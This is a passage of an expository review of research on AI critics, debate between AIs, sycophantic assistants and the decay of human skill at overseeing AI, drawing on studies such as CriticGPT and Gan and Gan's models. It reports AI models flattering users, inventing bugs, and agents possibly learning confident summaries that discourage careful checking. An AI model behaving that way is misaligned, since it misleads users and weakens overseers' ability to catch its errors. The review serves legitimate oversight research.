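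After giving a first impression, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers then read everyone's written feedback to see who had noticed the errors.

Over-reliance, here meaning failure to notice an error, was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that imagined changes (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The main results favour asking about assumptions over asking "what if", but don't clearly show that it works better than clicking "Proceed".

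People's impressions didn't match these results. Their ratings of their own critical thinking didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.61). People rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one, but doing both didn't significantly reduce over-reliance.

A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. Its accuracy estimates are 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally coded right answers as wrong. The four groups come out in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw results, and people appear to do better on drafts with errors than on drafts without, which is also the reverse of the raw results. If the researchers made this mistake, the assumptions exercise may have worked better than the main results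 suggest, but Ghosh and colleagues would have to confirm this.

The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, but only 45 finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the control group. If impatient people were more likely to quit when they had to do the exercise, those who stayed might have caught more errors even without it.

### Pointing to a problem without solving it

An AI tool can also leave more of the work to the person by revealing less. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) examined how people judged tutoring with the help of an AI's suggestions. When the AI added written reasoning, people became more likely to repeat its mistakes. Highlighting relevant passages had no measurable effect. A highlight shows people where to look but leaves them to work out what the passage means. This fits the earlier finding that an AI's questions helped people spot flawed arguments better than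 its explanations did.

A *provocation* is a short criticism attached to an AI suggestion. The idea grew out of Sarkar's proposal for AI that challenges its users. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations on 24 people who were using AI to shortlist charities for grants or bad films for a family movie night. The AI suggested criteria, such as the size of the grant. For half of the participants, the same tool also wrote a criticism of each criterion and showed it alongside it in a yellow box.

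The provocations made some people think. One person hadn't considered that a new charity can't have much of a track record. Another gave less weight to films' review scores after wondering how many people had scored them. But the numbers are inconclusive. People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists and made more comments about the criteria while working, but neither difference was significant. They rated their own reflection slightly lower. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed fairly large effects.

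People may also come to rely on the provocations. Those who saw them agreed less strongly that they had considered that the AI could be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in the other group; p = 0.039). They also felt that the system provided more security. Perhaps they assumed that the yellow boxes covered every problem. Any AI critic could have this effect, because a list of three flaws can look complete. But the researchers compared the groups on at least 30 questionnaire items, so one or two differences of this size would be unsurprising by chance.

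Participants also disagreed about whether a provocation should tell them what to do. Drosos and colleagues rank provocations by how much work they leave to the user. With the easiest, the tool applies a change automatically or offers a button for it. The hardest may require the user to find information that isn't in the spreadsheet. One participant wanted "a button that says do this action". Such a button would be convenient, but it would also let people accept a change without thinking about the criticism behind it.

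*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) describes a similar prototype but leaves open which kinds of provocation work best and when they should appear. The user's expertise probably matters. One participant in the shortlisting study who knew the subject said the provocations just reflected what they already knew. Von Davier and Forlizzi, who built tools for interpreting art and for spotting privacy problems in AI products, suggest adapting provocations to the user's expertise and preferences.

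### Critics that nitpick or flatter

Several people in the shortlisting study said they would ignore provocations that were obvious or gave them nothing to act on, the way they ignore cookie notices. Some of Fang's students instead lost confidence in their answers when AI readers objected to everything. A critic that always objects can therefore lead people either to dismiss criticism or to doubt good work.

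Like a nitpicking critic, a flattering one gives a verdict that doesn't depend on the quality of the work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments were about personal conflicts, but writers may also prefer a flattering critic for their drafts.

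Flattery can mislead people even when every statement is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who received information chosen based on their own hypotheses became more confident but got no closer to the truth. An AI critic could mislead a writer in the same way by mentioning only the evidence that supports their essay.

But an AI's useful information can outweigh some flattery, at least while people are using the AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a measurably flattering model and found that it improved people's accuracy on average when there was a right answer. It also made people's choices more alike, although many critics fear that flattery will drive people apart. Choices converged less when the model was made more flattering.

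The long-term effects are unknown. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that people who get constant praise from AI may become overconfident and worse at correcting themselves, but doesn't measure this. People who use AI mainly to confirm their answers may be especially at risk. Zahra and colleagues' statistics students mostly used it that way, and their self-ratings improved on eight of nine aspects of AI literacy, but not on understanding how AI can influence people's beliefs.

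Designers have some control over whether an assistant challenges its user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) created a flattering assistant by instructing it to find reasons the user may be right and never to contradict the user. An AI critic needs nearly the opposite instructions, along with permission to report that it found nothing wrong.

### Reviewing an article with an AI critic

Suppose an editor has 40 minutes to review an article claiming that a four-day week makes companies more productive. The evidence comes from 20 companies that volunteered to try it.

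The editor first reads the article alone and writes down a judgement: "Needs revision, because 20 companies is too few." The AI critic responds only after that. It highlights the sentence about volunteers and asks whether other companies would get the same result. It also objects that the article never explains how productivity was measured.

The editor checks both points. The first is a serious problem they had missed. The second is wrong, because a footnote explains the measure. The editor revises the review and adds an explanation in their own words: "Companies that volunteer for a trial may be the ones it suits best." The same reasoning applies to volunteers for a diet or a teaching method, so the editor may be able to use it without the AI.

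| Step | Evidence for it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The editor judges first | With enough time, Zhi and colleagues' participants did better if they started alone. Deciding first was one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions. | Whether people still write a real judgement after months of use |
| The critic asks a question about a passage | An AI's questions helped people spot flawed arguments more than its explanations did. | Whether questions help when the critic is often wrong, or improve later judgement without it |
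| The editor checks the objections and revises | Fang's students revised their answers for two weeks, then did better on a new paper without AI. | Whether revising helped, or just seeing the AI's improved answers, and whether the gain lasts for months |
| The editor explains the flaw | Ghosh and colleagues' participants noticed more errors after identifying assumptions than after imagining changes. | Whether explaining a flaw helps people find it in other work |

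The evidence is weakest for explaining the flaw, because identifying an AI's assumption is quite different from stating a general rule. Trattner's untested model predicts that practising such a rule would help.

Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side. They demonstrated it on a research paper but didn't measure its effect on reviewers. No tool can make that first evaluation thoughtful, though. An editor in a hurry could type "seems fine" to unlock the AI's evaluation, and might do so more often over time.

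The procedure also takes time. Among people with only 10 minutes in Zhi's experiment, those who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays, and 38% of them made little or no use of it once they had access. An editor with 10 minutes per article might write a better review by consulting the AI first, even if they learned less. A publisher that wants editors to think before they consult the AI has to give them enough time to do both.

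## Do AI critics help people judge AI output?

People who judge AI output often find it hard to check an AI critic's objections, because the output may be a long program or a legal argument in a field they don't know. In several experiments, AI critics and debates between AIs helped such people catch errors. But there is little evidence that people with this help do better than people who simply believe an AI that is usually right.

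These judgements matter because companies use them to train AI. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more answers like those rated highly. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer, which is usually easier than writing one. If they can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, training rewards answers that sound right, whether or not they are true. Julian Michael, a computer scientist then at New York University, described the problem to Quanta Magazine: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

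### Critics that find bugs and invent them

One proposed remedy is to give the judge an AI critic. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

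Researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers then rewarded the model for writing critiques like the ones the contractors had ranked highly.

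Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The human critics had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the human critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the specialised code.

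However, the contractors who compared the critiques could see a description of the known bug. The 63% therefore doesn't measure how well people can decide whether each complaint is true without that description, as they must when using a critic in real work.

Telling real bugs from invented ones is an important skill, because CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Critiques that contractors edited from CriticGPT's drafts contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques by people alone. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those by unaided people.

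The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Much of this difference probably comes from real errors, but a convincing false criticism would also lower ratings, and McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people. Today's models are far better programmers than GPT-4, so these rates are out of date.

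### Can people beat a model that is usually right?

People judging AI output could simply accept all of it, which takes no time and works well if the AI is good. Two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) allow a comparison with this strategy.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

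Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answers. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, and the two groups' improvements didn't differ significantly. The arguments helped when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. But people who read them gave less accurate probabilities overall, perhaps because extra doubt hurts accuracy when a model is right three times out of four.

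The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people got 72 of those right. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or no useful information from the model. In the other 40, about one in five of the 192, people worked out the answer by questioning the model, often after it contradicted itself. With a more consistent model, people would have fewer contradictions to notice.

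The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was again correct 75% of the time, and its reasoning. Half of them also got an AI-written list of things to check. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list included looking up the two verbs that distinguished the possible answers.

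People given a list of suggestions got 73% right, and people without one got 74%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. The lists may not have been very good, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong, though less so than when they were right. This happened even among people who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Suppose an AI's legal argument has five steps and only the last is wrong. A person who looks up the first four and finds them correct may feel surer of the conclusion without having checked the fifth.

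But the questions may be partly responsible. Whatever misled GPT-4 might also mislead a person searching the web, even one who hasn't seen an AI's answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure how confidence changes among people who research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

Ten people answered the questions without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited this tiny group separately, so its results are weak evidence. But seeing the AI's answer may pull everyone's accuracy towards the AI's, which would help people who do badly alone and hold back those who do well.

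### Why earlier results looked better

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to an unreliable AI did better than the AI alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that, on factual questions, people may have answered when they knew the answer and copied the AI when they didn't.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. An AI gets 70% right, regardless of which questions the person knows. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the AI on the other 60, of which it gets 42 right, they score 82, which is higher than either would score alone.

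| | Person alone | AI alone | Person who copies the AI when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 55 | 70 | 40 + 42 = 82 |
| Stronger AI that knows everything the person knows | 55 | 95 | 40 + 55 = 95 |

The person and the weaker AI together score 12 points higher than that AI alone, although the person never evaluates its reasoning. The person does not improve the stronger AI's score when paired with it.

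The evidence for this explanation is that on factual questions, people sent fewer messages before right answers (an average of 4.5) than before wrong ones (5.6). A repeat of the experiment showed a bigger difference. But people presumably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the longer conversations may not have caused the wrong answers. The reading-comprehension questions showed no such pattern, even though people with the AI beat the AI alone on those too. So copying when unsure may explain part of the earlier success, but probably not all.

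### Two AIs arguing in front of a judge

In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Judges' accuracy after a debate | Judges' accuracy with a single adviser |
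|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o debaters | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 debaters | 58% | 49% |

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debates between people, many from a university debating team, helped judges more than a single human adviser did. Debate and a single adviser showed no clear difference when GPT-4 took those roles, partly because GPT-4 was bad at making wrong answers convincing. Judges were right 87% of the time when a lone GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

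*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for a naive baseline. As in the science-fiction experiment, the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning relevant facts, which a trustworthy summary could also provide.

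Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges could question the AIs over three rounds. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61% before and 60% after).

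Debate outperformed the adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 5 points among sceptics. The paper labels the sceptics' result highly significant in a caption but not significant in the text (p = 0.2). The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4 to 10%.

The single adviser was a weak comparison for debate, though, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Their figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would be right about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37), the same as with debate. The model in Recchia's studies was right 75% of the time. Debate may therefore help people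 most when an AI is often wrong or deliberately misleading, and less when it is usually right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used much newer debaters and obscure scientific topics. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser didn't help. The 58% is consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people, which isn't significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing on these two-choice questions. Debate moved people away from false beliefs, but many still picked the wrong answer.

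*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a less successful project, in which people who couldn't program judged AI debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped that version of the project after two pilots.

### Do judges get better with experience?

These debate experiments give no good evidence that people get better at judging with practice. Carro's participants each judged a single debate. Rahman's judged about nine each on average, but the main results combine them. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate so that the judges could adjust their strategy, which should have helped them learn, but the main results compare types of debate, not each judge's early and late decisions.

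Judging debates seems to be a skill people can learn. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates between people right. When judges got such debates wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of cases and had stopped after one round in 25%. It seems practice could reduce both mistakes.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge a different claim on the same topic. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 1.0 after correction). Even a clear gain could have come from learning that supersonic airliners existed rather than from getting better at weighing arguments.

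### AI critics in peer review

Peer review shows how people use AI critique in real work, although the papers are mostly written by people. At ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, a randomised trial by Thakkar and colleagues gave some reviewers AI feedback on their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 27% of the reviewers who got feedback changed their reviews.

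Here the AI critiques a person's own work after they have formed a judgement, which makes this one of the more promising uses of a critic. But the 27% measures how often people acted on the feedback, not whether they noticed more of the paper's flaws or wrote a better first draft of their next review.

At AAAI-26, where the AI reviewed the papers directly, people rated its reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Biswas and colleagues report that reviewers thought the AI raised points a person would struggle to catch but missed others a person probably would have caught. Baumann and colleagues add that participants also found the AI more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors.

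Overall ratings like these can hide how often a critic is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists evaluate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviews scored higher overall than the human ones, although their individual criticisms were less often correct. Both results are possible because the scientists also judged whether each criticism was important and came with enough evidence. An editor could reasonably prefer the AI review and still need to reject more of its criticisms, so an editor who can't tell which ones are wrong might be better off with the human review.

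### Does AI critique steer what people look for?

A critic's list could draw people's attention away from anything not on it, which would be a form of automation bias. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. The list may have stopped them from looking further, or the critic may have already found everything they would have found, since contractors working alone caught fewer bugs than it did.

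A small example in Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, suggests that a shared critique can also make people's verdicts more alike. Four supervisors who received the same AI critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the ratings converged. If they did, the critique may have corrected some poor judgements or suppressed useful disagreement.

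AI critics tend to say similar things, which matters if their critique steers people. Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews of 60 papers and found that reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did (0.88 compared with 0.81 on a scale of textual similarity). The AI reviewers also reused questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in under 1%. The similarity score reflects wording as well as content, and the difference was much smaller in real conference reviews. Still, a second AI reviewer may add less than a second person would.

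Baumann and colleagues also had an AI rewrite papers without adding any new science, and the papers' AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. A reviewer who relies on AI scores could therefore reward style. Their finding that human scores predict acceptance better than AI scores is weaker evidence, because the people who decided on acceptance could generally see the human scores.

To test steering directly, researchers could plant two equally serious flaws in a document, have the critic point out only one, and see whether people who read the critique find the other flaw less often than people without a critic. They would also need to vary which flaw the critic mentions, in case one is easier to spot.

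### What happens when the critic is gone?

Almost all of these studies measure how well people perform with AI help, and hardly any test the same people later without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is typical. It tested AI help with reviewing court rulings against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers were more accurate with the AI because they generally followed its correct recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that their short study couldn't show whether people might come to rely on the AI too much or too little over weeks or months of use.

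A longer study could find either benefit or harm. McAleese and colleagues collected data for several months from contractors who planted bugs in code, then read and ranked critiques of it. That work might be excellent training in finding bugs, or it might get people used to waiting for a list of them. Asking the contractors to review a few unfamiliar programs alone, at the beginning and again at the end, would have been an easy way to start finding out.

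## Can people stay able to check AI as AI checkers improve?

People can probably remain able to check AI if they keep practising, but as AI checkers improve, employers have less reason to pay for that practice. Several mathematical models from 2026 show how an organisation could end up with an excellent checker and staff who can't cope without it. Nobody has yet tested these models by following a workplace for years, so they don't show how common the problem is.

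### Why a better checker can make skill less valuable

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, consider an organisation whose staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker. If the checker goes offline, or the software changes so much that the checker no longer covers part of it, experienced staff are supposed to take over. Gan and Gan ask what would keep those staff able to find the errors.

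In their model, future verification capacity is whatever survives of today's capacity plus whatever new practice and training add:

next period's capacity = *qK* + *u*

Here *K* is people's capacity now, *q* is the share that survives until the next period, and *u* is the capacity added by new practice and training. If people lose 15% of their capacity each period and training adds 0.3, capacity settles at 2, where the loss is also 0.3.

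The checker's quality affects how much practice and training the organisation chooses to pay for. In the model, the evidence that something is wrong comes from what anyone would notice, what trained people notice and what the checker reports. Evidence from these sources adds up, but each addition helps less than the last. The table applies Gan and Gan's formula to a team that wrongly flags 5% of sound work.

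| Checker | Errors caught without trained skill | Errors caught with one unit of skill | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 29.9% | about 17 points |
| Weak | 47.5% | 58.9% | about 11 points |
| Strong | 99.1% | 99.4% | under 1 point |

Skill that is worth a lot without a checker adds almost nothing alongside a strong one. Let *K* be a person's skill, *G* the quality of the checker, and *m* the chance of missing an error while the checker works. More skill lowers *m*, but by less when *G* is higher (∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0). An organisation for which training was only just worth the money would therefore cut it after buying a better checker.

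Better checkers don't always reduce investment in skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. A better checker can also increase investment in skill if the team is allowed false alarms on fewer than about 2.3% of sound items and catches less than half of the errors. The evidence for most errors is then too weak to report, and a better checker can bring it close enough to the reporting threshold that added skill gets the errors reported. But even under this limit, improving the checker reduces investment in skill if the checker alone already catches at least half of the errors.

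The result also depends on people contributing something while the checker is working properly. If their skill mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker wouldn't by itself make that skill less valuable.

### An excellent checker with a weak backup

Gan and Gan illustrate the model with three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each organisation chooses the practice and training that minimise its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. In each, the checker works for a long time and then fails.

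| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker misses fewer than 1% of errors while the checker works and nearly 79% when it first fails. Its staff still get a little training but do hardly better than people with none. The gap between this organisation and the one with the worst checker then narrows from about 54 points to 6 within ten periods, because it starts retraining staff immediately and the training takes effect by the next period.

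These results come from a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including the 15% loss of capacity per period. A period has no fixed length, so ten periods could be ten weeks or ten years.

The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the checker rarely fails. Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. A publisher of film reviews could reasonably accept that trade-off, but a hospital might not, because a lower average miss rate does not help patients treated during a failure.

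An organisation that can't accept this trade-off could require that staff always be able to catch a minimum share of errors without AI. In the illustration, a minimum of half adds no costs for the two organisations with weaker checkers, which already meet it, but raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. During a failure, the organisation could also tell staff to flag more doubtful cases. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but delays more sound work.

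Organisations that don't bear the full harm from errors invest even less. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

### Why training can't wait for a failure

The rapid recovery in that illustration depends on training taking effect by the next period. In many jobs training takes longer, and Gan and Gan use a separate example to show how much extra capacity people then need at the start.

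Suppose a team needs a capacity of 1 to meet its target, loses 10% of its capacity each period, and must wait four periods for new training to help. It has to make four rounds of decisions with the capacity it already has.

| Decision | Capacity if the team starts at 1 | Capacity if the team starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
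| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

A team that has just enough capacity when the checker fails falls short by its second decision. To still have the required capacity of 1 at its fourth decision, it needs to start with *K* = 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372. The exponent is 3 because the team makes its first decision before losing any capacity. In general, the team needs 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the required capacity, where *L* is the number of periods before training helps. With a delay of 12 periods, it would need about 3.2 times the required capacity.

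The requirement is lower if trainees are already due to finish their training during the failure, if experts can come from elsewhere, or if people regain their skill by checking by hand during the failure. There may be no requirement if the decision can wait. For example, a journal whose AI reviewer goes offline can delay publication for a week, so it may not need staff who can take over the same day.

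### Two more models of fading skill

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models individual workers instead of an organisation. In the model, AI help and skill both reduce the effort a task takes. If the AI is fully reliable and skill is held fixed, more AI help never lowers output. But workers gain skill through effort and lose it over time, and AI help reduces the effort that would have built their skill.

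An invented example shows how average output could fall as AI improves. Suppose low-skilled workers produce 10 units a day and high-skilled workers produce 14. With equal numbers of each, the average is 12. Better AI raises the high-skilled workers' output to 15. The low-skilled workers still produce 10, but with less effort, so fewer of them become high-skilled. If high-skilled workers eventually make up only 20% of the workforce, average output falls to 11 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15), even though output at each skill level is no lower than before.

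Aouad and colleagues find that this happens only if the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain from AI. They expect it with advanced or newly learned skills, which fade quickly, but not with basic skills that people hardly forget. If the AI sometimes fails, output can fall even without a loss of skill. People put in less effort the more the AI helps when it works, so they do worse when it fails, and that loss can outweigh the gain from better help.

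*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who hand more tasks to AI whenever it outperforms them. They end up either highly skilled and doing everything themselves or low-skilled and delegating everything, depending on their initial skill and habits. Better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill. Beginners are the most vulnerable, because even modest delegation can put them on that path.

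The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all assume that skill fades when people stop using or training it. They also apply mainly to tools that reduce practice. An editor who reviews every manuscript before reading the AI's objections is still practising, so the models give much less reason to expect the editor's skill to decline.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

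Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little human direction.

People overseeing an agent often have their own work to finish. The agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and asks for permission so often that people start approving without looking. Over time, they get less practice at the underlying task. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage careful checking.

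This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to AI agents. Older research on automation gives good support to the part about attention, but there is less support for the claim about lasting loss of ability. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from self-reports and from people who used AI to do a task, not from repeated tests of people who oversee agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, describing research on AI use and critical thinking as "nascent".

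Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and following a long plan as it unfolds is harder than judging a page. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations from the agent wouldn't be enough, because people rarely examine explanations in detail and the explanations can be wrong.

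### More work for each reviewer

Even people who keep their skills may not have time to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. It used records of 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

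These percentages suggest that reviewers were losing practice, but the number of changes had also tripled. The table converts the percentages to approximate counts for every 100 changes the company used to handle.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Changes with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Changes with any human review | 89 | 211 |
| Changes with no human review | 11 | 99 |

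Reviewers seem to have had about as much practice at careful reviewing as before. They wrote comments on more changes in total, and the typical reviewer still did so about three times a month. The bigger difference is that about nine times as many changes went through without a human review. Reviewers may still have lost practice at writing code, since AI was labelled as the author of about 90% of changes by the end.

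The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that reversals don't capture every defect or show whether the code will be hard to maintain. An undiscovered security hole, for example, doesn't lead to a reversal.

Other evidence on workload suggests the same, though less clearly. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more changes needed review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Changes with traces of AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to have a human review, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific AI users may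 therefore account for much of the gap.

### Can people practise something else?

Some people expect AI to take over routine checking and human skill to move to higher-level judgement. A programmer might stop looking for missing brackets and spend the time deciding whether a feature is safe to build. Some of them cite research by the economist David Autor showing that automation replaces some tasks but increases demand for others that require judgement.

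That is a good reason to think people will still have valuable work to do. But people don't learn judgement just because it is in greater demand. He and colleagues also cite evidence that it is still mostly experienced developers who can check AI-written code well. Many of them presumably learned to do this by writing and fixing code, and it isn't known whether beginners can learn it without years of that work. The answer may differ between fields. People can learn to judge a restaurant without working as a chef, but a reviewer who has never analysed data may miss a subtle statistical error.

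People could also practise in simulations. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. An editor could practise on old manuscripts with known flaws and learn immediately which flaws they had missed. Real work rarely gives such prompt feedback, so a few hours of these exercises might teach more than a week of ordinary reviewing.

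But the exercises might not cover the range of problems people meet in real work. Bainbridge had the same worry about simulating faults that nobody had foreseen. A set of flawed manuscripts from 2020 may contain few of the mistakes in today's AI-written manuscripts. Gan and Gan conclude that each task needs its own test of whether the exercises work, because hours of training don't show that people have learned.

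### What a mathematical proof leaves to people

For some software, a machine-checked proof can reduce the need for human judgement. In *formal verification*, someone writes down exactly what a program must do and then proves mathematically that it does so. A small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI makes things up while writing the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again.

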